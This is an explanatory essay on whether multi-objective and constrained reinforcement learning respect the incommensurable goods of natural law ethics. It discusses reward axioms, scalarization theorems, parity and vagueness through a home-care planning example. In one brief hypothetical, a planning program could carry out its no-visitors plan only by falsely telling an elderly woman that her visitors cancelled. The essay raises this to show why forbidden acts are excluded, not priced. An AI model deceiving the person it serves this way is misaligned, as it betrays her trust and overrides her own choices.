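# Do multi-objective and constrained learning designs honor plural goods or postpone weighing them?

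## What are plural goods, and how does a learning agent pursue them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the standard design, the reward at each step is a single number, so the designer has to combine everything that matters into it, such as speed and safety for a vehicle or comfort and cost for a heating system. Two families of methods relax this requirement. Multi-objective methods keep a separate reward for each aim, and constrained methods maximize one reward while keeping other quantities within limits.

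Some moral philosophers object to combining separate rewards into one number. According to natural law ethics, a tradition that draws on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, several distinct goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, make a human life go well, and they have no common unit in which to add them up. An engineer who keeps the rewards separate seems to agree, but the machine still has to act, and whatever it does will favor some goods over others. Somebody may therefore still be weighing the goods, only later or without calling it weighing.

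### The basic goods

A basic good is something worth pursuing for its own sake. Aquinas approached the idea in the thirteenth century by asking whether natural law contains one precept or many. Grisez (1965) explains in *The First Principle of Practical Reason* that Aquinas answered many, because people have several natural inclinations and reason grasps the object of each as a good. People tend to preserve themselves, as everything else does, and to mate and raise young, as other animals do. Only people are inclined to know the truth about God and to live in society.

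Germain Grisez later worked this into a modern theory with Joseph Boyle and John Finnis. Their way of finding the goods is to ask people why they are doing something, and to keep asking. Someone enters a contest to win, wants to win for the prize money, and wants the money to pay for a doctor. Ask why she wants to be well, and she has no further reason to give and needs none. Winning and money are instrumental goods; health is a basic one. Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, sort the reasons at which such questioning stops into seven categories:

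- life, including health and safety
- knowledge and aesthetic experience
- some degree of excellence in work and play
- harmony with other people, from living at peace to friendship
- inner peace, where a person's feelings do not fight one another or her judgment
- peace of conscience, where her judgments, choices and conduct agree
- harmony with God, the gods or some other more-than-human source of meaning

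People receive life, knowledge and skill partly as gifts, before they have chosen anything. But choosing is part of having the forms of harmony. Friendship, for example, requires choosing to act as a friend. The list of basic goods has changed over the years, and Tollefsen, a later member of the school, counts marriage as a separate one in his overview, *The New Natural Law Theory*. For machine design, the claim about how the goods relate to one another matters more than their exact number.

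### No common measure

Grisez and colleagues argue that basic goods are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit of value. If two basic goods had a common measure, either they would be the same kind of thing in different amounts, and so not two categories, or both would reduce to some prior thing that measures them. That prior thing would then be the real reason for pursuing them, and neither would be basic. Commensuration, which puts different goods on one scale so that an amount of one equals an amount of another, therefore misdescribes them. Grisez and colleagues conclude that no basic good, taken simply as such, is better than another.

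The argument doesn't fully support that conclusion, because things can lack a common unit and still be ranked. The ancient Greeks, for example, could see that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) notes, they had no irrational numbers and so could not state how much longer.

*Value Comparability in Natural Law Ethics* (Shea, 2022) uses the distinction between incommensurable and incomparable values to clarify a dispute among natural law theorists. Values are incommensurable when no single scale of units measures them, and incomparable when nobody can compare them in value at all. All natural law theorists accept that the basic goods are incommensurable. Grisez's followers, known as new natural law theorists, hold that the goods are also incomparable. Defenders of the older, classical version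 typically rank the goods, most often with those of reason at the top.

Shea sides with the classical camp on comparison, but claims only that some goods are comparable in some cases, other things being equal. In one example, a person who falls dangerously ill must choose between dinner with a friend and a trip to the hospital. Health matters more here, and we can see that without a unit of measurement. In a companion article, *Value Incommensurability in Natural Law Ethics* (2023), Shea finds the main arguments for incomparability unconvincing.

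The new natural lawyers have ways of explaining such judgments without ranking the goods. Koons, a critic of the school, counts four in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*. A person may go by her feelings or by commitments she has already made, one option may break a moral norm, or one good may depend causally on another. Causal dependence explains the hospital example, since the woman has to survive to enjoy any more dinners. Prior commitments explain another of Shea's examples, the artist for whom finishing a masterpiece is worth more than going for a run. A third example, that making up with a former best friend adds more to a life than reading the day's newspaper, is harder to explain without ranking the goods. Neither good depends on the other, and the judgment does not seem to depend on anyone's life plan. That leaves feelings, and Koons doubts that a feeling can justify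 a choice unless it is evidence of some real difference in value. The critics seem right on this point.

Even so, a strict believer in incommensurable goods need not think every choice is arbitrary. George (1992) considers a man who can either save a small child at no risk or play golf for another hour. The man ought to save the child, and George holds that one can accept this while denying that the two values share any measure.

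"Incommensurable" may describe goods or options, which causes some of the difficulty. Health and friendship are goods. A hospital visit tonight and a dinner tonight are options, and each may involve several goods to some degree. Grisez and colleagues admit that they sometimes conflated two claims, one about categories of good and one about options. The second holds even within a single category. Someone with only one set of reasons for taking a holiday can still find that the beach and the mountains each have an appeal the other lacks.

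Conversely, two values may have no ranking in the abstract while many of their instances are easy to rank, as Chang notes in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. Chang supposes that justice and mercy have no common unit. A state's policy of proportional punishment still does more for its political legitimacy than a parking attendant's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Chang adds that any comparison must be made in some respect, which here is legitimacy.

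It is therefore clearer to use "incommensurable" only for goods and "preferential gap" for a pair of options where neither is preferred and the two are not equal. Philosophers dispute what explains such gaps. The options may be incomparable, it may be vague which is better, or they may stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which Chang calls parity. The term "preferential gap" is neutral among these explanations. A machine chooses only among options, so it encounters preferential gaps. The thesis that goods are incommensurable bears on the machine through the numbers people give it.

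### What a learning agent does with a reward

Ding (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the field's central idea is to specify the agent's goal and leave open how it should behave. The agent is a program that, at each step, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and learning means improving that policy.

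The same terms apply to very different tasks. In the chess example from McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026), the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the reward, given at the end of the game, is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In a dialogue, the state is what the speakers have said so far, and an action is the next word or sentence.

An action that earns a high reward now can lead to low rewards later, so the agent considers the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Because chance affects what happens, the agent aims to maximize the expected return,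 the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Mathematicians call this set-up a Markov decision process. It has five parts: the set of states S, the set of actions A, the probabilities P of moving from one state to another after an action, the reward function R, and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. To solve the process is to find the best policy, π*:

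π* = arg max over π of E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The agent's goal is to find the policy π with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards. Here s₀ and a₀ are the initial state and action, s₁ and a₁ are those one step later, and so on. Murphy points out that this is a case of the principle of maximum expected utility, which economists and decision theorists apply to rational choice in general.

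For the natural law theorist, the important term is the reward function, R. In Ding's definition, R returns a scalar, or single number, and the mathematics works the same wherever that number comes from. If health and friendship both matter, somebody has to convert them into amounts of one thing before the agent can begin learning.

### A week of home care

For example, a program might plan each week for an 84-year-old widow who lives alone and is recovering from a broken hip. The state is the information the program has on Monday morning: how she is walking, which carers are free, and who visited her last week. An action is a booking. For simplicity, each policy is a plan that the program repeats every week, with separate scores from 0 to 10 for health and company. On the list of basic goods, health belongs to the first category and company to harmony with other people.

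| Plan | Health | Company | What the week looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | Daily nursing and physiotherapy, one short call from a neighbor |
| A+ | 8.5 | 2 | Plan A with a slightly better exercise program |
| B | 2 | 8 | Most days out with friends, hardly any physiotherapy |
| C | 4 | 4 | Some treatment and some visits |
| D | 3 | 3 | Plan C with a little less of both |
| F | 8.2 | 0 | Plan A with no visitors at all, which cuts infections |

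Each score compares plans only on its own scale, so an 8 for health and an 8 for company are not equal amounts of anything. The second claim of Grisez and his co-authors gives reason to doubt even a single scale for health, because less pain and a steadier walk are different benefits. The example grants the engineer both scales to focus on how they relate.

Some pairs are easy to rank. C beats D on both counts, and A+ beats A on health and matches it on company. F against A takes a little judgment. F is ahead by 0.2 on health, but most people would give that up to spare her a week without seeing a friend, and they would not first work out what a point of company is worth. A against B is harder. Her doctor might favor A and her oldest friend B, and she might see the case for both. The plans do not seem exactly equal either, because replacing A with A+ would then settle the question, and it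 would hardly do so. If that is right, A and B form a preferential gap.

F's scores do not reflect that she would never agree to it. The program could therefore carry out F only by telling her, falsely, that her visitors had cancelled.

### Four tests

The four tests below are this report's own, since none of these philosophers offers a checklist for machines. A design may pass some and fail others.

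1. Does the design state an exchange rate? A rule that adds the two scores does so openly: one point of health buys one point of company. Where no such figure appears in the code, it is worth asking whether one could work it out from what the program does.

2. Can it tell a preferential gap from equality and from clear preference? Addition gives A and B 10 points each and so reports a tie. With a real tie it would be fine to toss a coin. With a gap there may be good reason to stop and ask her, and with C and D there is no reason to bother her at all.

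3. Who fixes the rate, when, and in whose view? An engineer may set it before training, or her family may set it in effect by picking a plan from a menu. She may also decide for herself each Monday. The difference matters to new natural lawyers in particular, since on their account a person may reasonably give one good priority in her own life through her own commitments. A software vendor's setting, in a file that she will never see, is no commitment of hers.

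4. Are forbidden acts removed before weighing, or priced? New natural law theorists hold that certain kinds of act are always wrong, and Tollefsen includes lying among them. A program that charges itself five points for a lie will still tell one when it stands to gain six. If the design excludes lies from the start, F never reaches the list of plans, however high its health score.

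## What does a single reward assume about the goods it adds up?

The simplest planner for the widow's week would add her health and company scores and look for the plan with the highest total. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, has proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal, a claim he calls the reward hypothesis. If he is right, plural goods pose no special problem for an engineer, who only has to find the right number for each.

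### Four axioms

The mathematics behind the hypothesis is older than reinforcement learning. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found four conditions, or axioms, under which a single number can represent a person's preferences among options, including gambles.

| Axiom | Requirement | Home-care case |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is at least as good as the other | She ranks A against B, or finds them exactly equal |
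| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in circles | If she prefers A+ to A, and A to F, she prefers A+ to F |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both sides, at the same odds, does not change which side is better | If she prefers A to F, she prefers a coin toss between A and C to one between F and C |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one | At some odds, a gamble between A+ and F is as good to her as A for certain |

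If her preferences satisfy all four, we can give each option a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Her preferences between gambles determine these numbers once we choose two of them. Suppose she finds A for certain as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of A+ and a 10% chance of F. If we give F a utility of 0 and A+ a utility of 1, A must have a utility of 0.9. If we give F 20 and A+ 70 instead, A must have 65, and her choices stay the same.

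Because the numbers are arbitrary in this way, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a sentence. The meaning lies in the preferences over policies that the rewards express, so a reward of 7 is not seven units of anything. This gives the engineer a partial defense, since assigning a number to a plan doesn't yet imply that health and company are the same kind of thing in different amounts. But such a number exists only if the preferences satisfy the axioms, and completeness is already doubtful. It allows a person to be equally happy with either of two plans, but a person with a preferential gap between A and B violates it.

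The usual way of collecting data hides the problem. Developers who train AI systems on human judgments generally make people pick one of two alternatives. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes this practice because people can't answer that the two are incomparable, so a fully rational person can appear less than rational. If the widow's daughter had to choose between A and B ten times and picked each five times, the data would look the same whether she was indifferent, careless or torn.

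### When the reward hypothesis holds

In reinforcement learning, the options are histories, such as everything that happens in a month of care. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a preference ordering over histories and gambles among them. The four axioms give every history a utility, so the engineer could reward each step by the utility it adds. But that reward might depend on everything that happened before, while standard algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

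Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step in front of two histories, and the strength of the preference between them may change only by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends on that step alone. In terms of utilities:

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is the step, h is the history that follows it, u is utility and r is the reward. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms.

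The fifth axiom fails if, say, she wants visitors on Tuesday only when nobody came on Monday. An engineer can often repair this kind of failure by recording Monday's visitors in Tuesday's state. Adding information to the state will not repair a failure of completeness, because it will not create a preference between A and B if nobody has one.

Bowling and colleagues present their theorem as a full list of the hypothesis's requirements, not as a confirmation or refutation. They consider the objection that a self-driving taxi has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use, and answer that a vector of rewards can express more goals than a single reward, but only by violating at least one axiom. The real disagreement is over whether this counts against the goals or the axioms. A decision theorist who regards the axioms as requirements of rationality will think the extra goals defective, while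 a natural law theorist who thinks that reasonable people have preferential gaps will reject the completeness axiom.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note that completeness requires every pair of experiences to be comparable, even a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They conclude that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that reject both incomparability and incommensurability. They want researchers to know what rewards exclude and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but not to give up rewards.

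They are right about incomparability, but completeness alone does not rule out incommensurability. Suppose the widow's doctor ranks plans by health and looks at company only to break ties. This ranking is complete, but no amount of company makes up for even the smallest loss of health, so the two goods have no exchange rate. Continuity is the axiom that excludes this ranking, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) accordingly credits continuity with making a single scalar utility sufficient. Continuity also excludes the view that a slightly better exercise program is never worth any chance of deceiving her, however small.

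### Why the reward has to be a weighted sum

Many engineers who keep several rewards do have a rule for ranking every policy, and so have no quarrel with completeness. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that even then a single reward can express only one kind of rule. They start from k separate rewards and write J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π) for the expected discounted sum of each one under a policy π. A rule takes these k figures for every policy and puts the policies in order. Their Theorem 1 states that if any single Markov reward produces the same order, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does so too:

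R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

The weights w₁, …, wₖ are constants, the same in every state.

The proof describes each policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, on average, with later occasions discounted. Any expected return is the sum of the list's entries, each multiplied by its reward, so it is a linear function of the list. The rule depends only on J₁ to Jₖ, so two policies that agree on all of these must agree on the single return. The possible policies are varied enough for this to hold in every direction around a given list. A linear function that stays the same whenever k other linear functions do must be a weighted sum of them.

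In the widow's case, the reward must therefore give health one fixed weight and company another. Three ordinary rules cannot be expressed this way.

One way to judge a plan is by whichever good scores lowest. By that rule, C gets 4, D gets 3, and A and B get 2 each. A weighted sum puts C ahead of A only if company has more than twice the weight of health, and puts C ahead of B only if health has more than twice the weight of company. No positive weights meet both conditions. Negative weights can, but they would also put D ahead of C, although D has less of both goods.

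A weighted sum can give health strict priority on the six plans alone, as long as company has less than a tenth of the weight of health. It can't do so once the program may also choose between plans at random each week. One such mixture may then have a thousandth of a point more average health than another, but almost a whole point less company. Any positive weight on company will put some pair of mixtures in the wrong order, and with a weight of zero, company can no longer break ties.

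A constraint fails because it violates independence. Suppose the rule is to maximize health as long as company averages at least 3. D meets the limit and A does not, so D ranks above A. Now let the program toss a fair coin each week between one of these plans and B:

| Mixture | Average health | Average company |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 5 | 5 |
| D or B | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with A is better for her health, so the ranking has reversed. A ranking by weighted sum can never reverse like this, because B contributes the same amount to both mixtures. Bowling and colleagues use an example of the same form to show that constrained problems can violate independence.

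Skalse and Abate note some exceptions, all trivial. For example, if every possible policy meets the limit, the constraint rules nothing out and a single reward is enough. Their intuition for the general result is that a planner that always helps whichever good is behind may need to remember how much of each she has already had. But with a Markov reward, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

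The theorem resembles one that John Harsanyi proved in welfare economics in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if a group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. Skalse and Abate replace the members with objectives. Their theorem does not simply follow from Harsanyi's, which assumes a finite number of outcomes and covers every possible gamble over them, whereas an agent may face infinitely many histories and its policies can produce only some of the gambles.

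Harsanyi assumed that the group as a whole has preferences that an expected utility can represent. Applying his reasoning to goods requires the same assumption about a person's overall view of her life. The natural law theorist, who believes in preferential gaps, rejects this second assumption.

### Reproducing a choice

An engineer can still use a single reward to make any deterministic, stationary policy optimal. Such a policy always responds to the same state with the same action, so the agent can be given a reward of 0 for taking that action and −1 for taking any other. Skalse and Abate give this construction, and they accept that if a task is just a policy to carry out, the question of what a reward can express is rather trivial for policies of this kind.

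Suppose the widow, her doctor and her daughter discuss the plans and settle on C. No positive weights on health and company would put C ahead of both A and B, but a reward of 0 for booking C and −1 for booking anything else makes the program book C every week.

The engineer has reproduced their choice but not the valuation behind it. This reward ranks D, which is nearly as good as C, level with F, which requires lying to her. If C becomes unavailable because a carer is ill, the program has no basis for preferring D to F. Skalse and Abate focus on the whole ordering for a similar reason. In complex environments, learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies they do find.

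A reward under which C is optimal does not prove that the family weighed health against company on one scale, because an engineer could write such a reward for any plan, even one chosen at random. Someone still has to decide between the plans, since the family had to choose C before the engineer could write the reward.

A single reward cannot even express some choices. Suppose the family, unable to rank A and B, wants the program to toss a coin between them each week. No Markov reward makes the coin toss the only optimal policy, because whenever it is optimal, always booking A and always booking B are optimal too. Or suppose the family would accept treatment in odd weeks and friends in even weeks, or the reverse, but not the same thing every week. If the state shows only whether the week is odd or even, any reward that makes both alternating policies optimal also makes treatment every week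 optimal. Abel and Ho restate a general result of this sort, that in any finite environment there is some way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no Markov reward can express.

### The "Reward is enough" debate

In 2021 and 2022, two groups of researchers argued over whether a single reward could be the basis of general intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence arise from maximizing reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that minimizes hunger, for instance, has to recognize good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. Sutton was a co-author, but the paper's claim is about which abilities emerge from pursuing a goal, while his reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. *Reward is enough* discusses plural aims only briefly,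 noting that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations are the problem, because a linear weighting will never select some of the possible trade-offs, whatever its weights, and no scalar can represent a strict priority. Silver and colleagues had also argued that a general method is better than one for special cases such as multiple objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answered that the multi-objective method is the more general one, since a single reward is a vector with one entry.

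Skalse and Abate's theorem later supported the point about weightings, but only for Markov rewards, and Silver and colleagues did not limit themselves to these. A reward that depends on the whole history could penalize any month in which the widow saw nobody. It still could not set a minimum for how much company she has on average across all the ways the month might go, because such a minimum violates the independence axiom, which ranking outcomes by an expected sum always satisfies.

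Vamplew and colleagues also gave practical reasons for keeping rewards separate. If the widow stops caring about walking unaided and mainly wants to see her friends, a program that has learned about both goods can change plans almost at once, while one that has only received the total has to learn again. Separate rewards also make it easier to explain a bad outcome, because people can see what trade-off the program made and what a different one would have produced. This matters because the engineers who build a system are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not be the people responsible for its use.

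These are good reasons, but they do not amount to a defense of incommensurable goods. Vamplew and colleagues describe human moral values as incommensurable, but the agent they propose computes a set of policies and picks the one that best fits a utility function, which people can inspect and revise. They disagree with Silver and colleagues largely about what form the trade-off takes, who sets it and when. Their agent would also hand a decision back to people when it is too uncertain about which trade-off they want. But people with a preferential gap may have no preferred trade-off for the agent to discover.

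A weighting can easily go unnoticed. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of Hopper, a standard test in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to move forward. Its reward multiplies forward speed by 1.5 and a term for control effort by 0.001, then adds a bonus for staying upright. One unit of speed therefore counts as much as 1,500 units of the effort term, in a task that researchers usually treat as having a single objective.

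Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept Bowling and colleagues' theorem but argue that living things break its axioms. They concede that having several drives is not enough to break them. A fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number, and if their relative importance varies with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. This weakens one of Vamplew and colleagues' arguments, which relied on evidence that the relative importance the brain gives to different drives changes with context.

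Hamidi and Deacon argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank on one scale. But this compares species and does not show that any single organism has gaps in its preferences. Their case against independence is stronger. Body temperature and blood chemistry have lethal limits, so an animal must keep them within bounds and gains nothing by maximizing them. An animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death below a limit is solving a constrained problem, and its preferences can reverse just as the ranking of A and D did.

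## What is the difference between incomparable, equal, vague and on a par?

A defender of the completeness axiom can say that the week of treatment (A) and the week with friends (B) are equally good. The best-known argument against this answer uses A+, the version of A with a slightly better exercise program.

### The small-improvement argument

Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, set the argument out in three premises and a conclusion:

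1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

Premises 2 and 3 rule out equality. If two people are the same height, anyone taller than one of them is taller than the other. Similarly, if A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B because it is better than A. Premise 2 is safe, because A+ has half a point more health than A and the same amount of company. The argument therefore depends on whether premises 1 and 3 are true.

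Philosophers often use the more serious example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who, during the German occupation of France, had to choose between staying with his mother, who badly needed him, and trying to reach England to join the Free French Forces. Suppose he hears of a slightly safer route. If leaving and staying had been equally good, this improvement would make leaving better than staying, but it doesn't seem to.

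This makes a tie hard to believe, but it doesn't establish which relation holds instead, because premises 1 and 3 rest on how the options seem. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, points out that the argument does not show whether the options are incomparable or whether the vagueness of "better" leaves their ranking indeterminate. The student may also not know which option is better.

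### An unknown right answer

On the epistemic view, either one plan is better or the two are exactly equal, but people don't know which. For example, if A is slightly better than B, premise 1 is false.

If there is one correct weight for health but nobody knows it, the natural advice is to inquire, and to hedge if the decision can't wait. Suppose the weight is somewhere between 0 and 1, with the rest going to company. Plans A and B could then each be worth anything from 2 to 8 points, while the middling plan C is worth 4 whatever the weight is. If every weight is equally likely, A and B are each worth 5 on average, so choosing C means giving up an average of one point to avoid the worst outcome. Hedging like this makes sense only if there is a correct weight.

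Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that ignorance can't explain every case. Suppose you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to you than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of. A skeptic can reply that nobody has this authority over which career or which week of care is better.

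Chang therefore adds an argument that doesn't depend on judging a particular pair. A career in law is better than one in philosophy if it pays enough, and worse if it pays little enough. Chang assumes that a single dollar can never turn the worse of two such different careers into the better one. It follows that at some salary in between, neither is better. They can't be equal at that salary, because fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn the worse career into the better one.

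Someone who holds the epistemic view has to say that a dollar does make the difference at some exact salary, though nobody can identify which. In a later chapter, *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang allows that there may be an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but finds such precision hard to believe of careers or justice. The epistemic view is hard to believe in those cases, but it is coherent, and it lets decision theorists keep the completeness axiom.

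### No comparison at all

The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz accepted all three premises and concluded that the options are incomparable. Andersson and Herlitz quote his test from a 1986 book. Under this test, two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and one of them could improve without becoming better than the other.

Raz also gave a reason to expect some goods to be incomparable. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, they think that companionship and money cannot be compared, and they need not think that companionship is worth more. He holds that believing the two are incomparable is part of being capable of companionship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang objects that incomparability would then depend on which social conventions a person takes part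 in.

A person who faces incomparable options may pick either. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that choosing an option is reasonable as long as no available option is better. Of the widow's plans, A+ and B pass this test, while A fails because A+ is better and D fails because C is better. Raz thought that reason supports choosing either option, since there are good reasons for each, and that the person's will determines which one they choose.

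Chang disagrees, holding that a choice is justified by how the options compare. If they don't compare at all, we can't rationally justify choosing either, which would be alarming if hard choices are as common as they seem.

### Parity

Raz's conclusion follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. Chang calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and rejects it. The main reason to believe in a fourth relation, parity, is the chaining argument.

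The argument compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Suppose neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Imagine a line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, who is very bad, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, and so comparable with him. Chang's principle is that, between two very different artists, one small change in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Each step back up the line is such a change, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo. A fourth relation, besides more, less and equally creative, must therefore hold between Mozart and Michelangelo.

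The same reasoning works for the widow's plans. If A's health score were 1 instead of 8, B would beat it on both counts. We could then raise the score back to 8, a tenth of a point at a time. If no tenth of a point can make the plans incomparable, the original A is comparable with B.

Chang limits the principle to cases where people can balance one respect against another. It fails if one option is better than another only when it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. By that rule, B is better than a plan that scores 2 for health and 2 for company, but not better than one that scores 2.1 and 2, so adding a tenth of a point for health makes the pair incomparable. New natural lawyers deny that anyone can weigh one basic good against another, so they can consistently reject the principle.

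The chaining argument also resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains one by one does. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chaining argument relies in the same way on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang replies that things can be more or less bald but not more or less comparable, though she admits this may not be decisive. The case for parity therefore depends on showing that hard comparisons are not vague.

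If two options are on a par, Chang advises committing to one of them. If the widow commits to the aim of walking unaided again, she creates a new reason for A, which may make it the better choice for her. She may instead drift, choosing a plan for the reasons that already favor it without committing herself. Nobody else can make this commitment for her, as with the personal commitments that new natural lawyers describe.

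### Vagueness

The moral philosopher John Broome thinks hard comparisons are vague in the way baldness is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle the question. *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, his chapter in the same collection, treats "better" as a word with many sharpenings, or ways of making it precise. One option is definitely better than another only if it is better on every sharpening.

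In the widow's case, each sharpening could be a weight for health, with the remaining weight on company. Suppose the health weights run from 0.4 to 0.6. The table gives each plan's weighted total at three of them.

| Weight for health | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.40 | 4.60 | 5.60 |
| 0.49 | 4.94 | 5.19 | 5.06 |
| 0.60 | 5.60 | 5.90 | 4.40 |

A+ beats A at every weight, so it is definitely better. A beats B only when the weight for health is above 0.5, and A+ beats B only when it is above 0.48. Premise 3 is therefore true on some sharpenings and false on others, so the small-improvement argument fails.

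Broome once argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability or parity. We can compare the student's option of staying with a series of possible crossings, from nearly hopeless to easy. If, for a range of crossings in the middle, leaving is definitely not better than staying, not worse and not equal, then that range must have blurred edges, because "better" is vague. At the upper edge, leaving would definitely not be worse than staying, but it would be unclear whether it was better. Broome found this puzzling, because leaving already seems to have the advantage. By his collapsing principle, leaving is then definitely better. But that means the edge can't be blurred, so the range can't exist.

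Elson has a counterexample, which Broome now accepts. When choosing a holiday, Elson prefers large countries to others but otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France may be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. That could be true only if France were definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction.

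Broome thinks the example is contrived and now relies more on the observation that hard comparisons seem to come in degrees. The safer the crossing, the stronger the case for leaving, even while the choice remains hard. Vagueness can explain this, because a safer crossing makes leaving better on more sharpenings. Similarly, A beats B on half the range of weights, and A+ beats B on 60%. A person may choose any option that is best on some sharpening, though on Broome's view the choice may be permissible only to some degree.

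Chang objects that a decree can settle a borderline case but not a hard choice. An official who has to sort men into bald and not bald can toss a coin for the doubtful ones, and a colleague who sorts them differently doesn't really disagree with him. But if an engineer decrees that a "better" week is one with a higher total when health has a weight of 0.5, the widow and her daughter can still disagree about whether she should spend the week with her friends.

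Some defenders of vagueness attribute this leftover question to the high stakes, or to the knowledge that sensible people would decide differently. Chang answers that the question remains even when a teacher compares two children's finger paintings and little depends on the result. This is a strong objection if sharpenings are only meanings of a word. Broome's defenders could reply that each sharpening is a serious view about how much the goods matter, but that would bring them close to Wlodek Rabinowicz's theory.

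### Permissible preferences

Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, defines comparisons of value by the preferences that reason requires or permits in people who know both options. One option is better if reason requires them to prefer it, and two are equal if reason requires indifference. Two options are on a par if reason permits preferring the first and also permits preferring the second. Rabinowicz took this account of parity from the philosopher Joshua Gert. It allows for Chang's fourth relation without relying on the chaining argument.

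Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, add that commensurability comes in degrees. They find it impossible to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. They find it easier to favor Einstein over Chopin, and easier still over Schumann, and they consider him simply a greater genius than Salieri. They measure the degree by the share of permissible rankings that put one option above the other. An option is "almost better" if almost all permissible rankings put it first.

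Different rankings typically come from different weights on the relevant criteria. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 can therefore represent the permissible weights, meaning those a reasonable judge could adopt. A ranks above F, the plan with no visitors, at every weight in this range, which is why people can rank that pair without an exact exchange rate. The ranking of A and B, however, depends on which permissible weight is used.

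This account explains why hard comparisons come in degrees as well as Broome's does, so those degrees are no reason to prefer vagueness. Vagueness can also be added to the model, as *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) shows. It might be unclear, for instance, whether 0.61 is a permissible weight.

The main difficulty is defining preference. If preferring A to B means judging that A is better, then preferring either plan is a mistake whenever neither is better, and it is odd to call such preferences permissible. The definition of "better" would also be circular, because it would rely on judgments about what is better. Rabinowicz first answered that a preference is a disposition to choose. In *Value Relations Revisited*, he reinterprets it as favoring one thing more than another, so two people can have opposite preferences without either being mistaken.

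Chang still rejects defining value by preference, and it is natural to think that both preferences are permissible because neither plan is better, rather than the reverse. An engineer doesn't have to settle which fact explains the other, since the same set of rankings and the same mathematics describe the gap either way.

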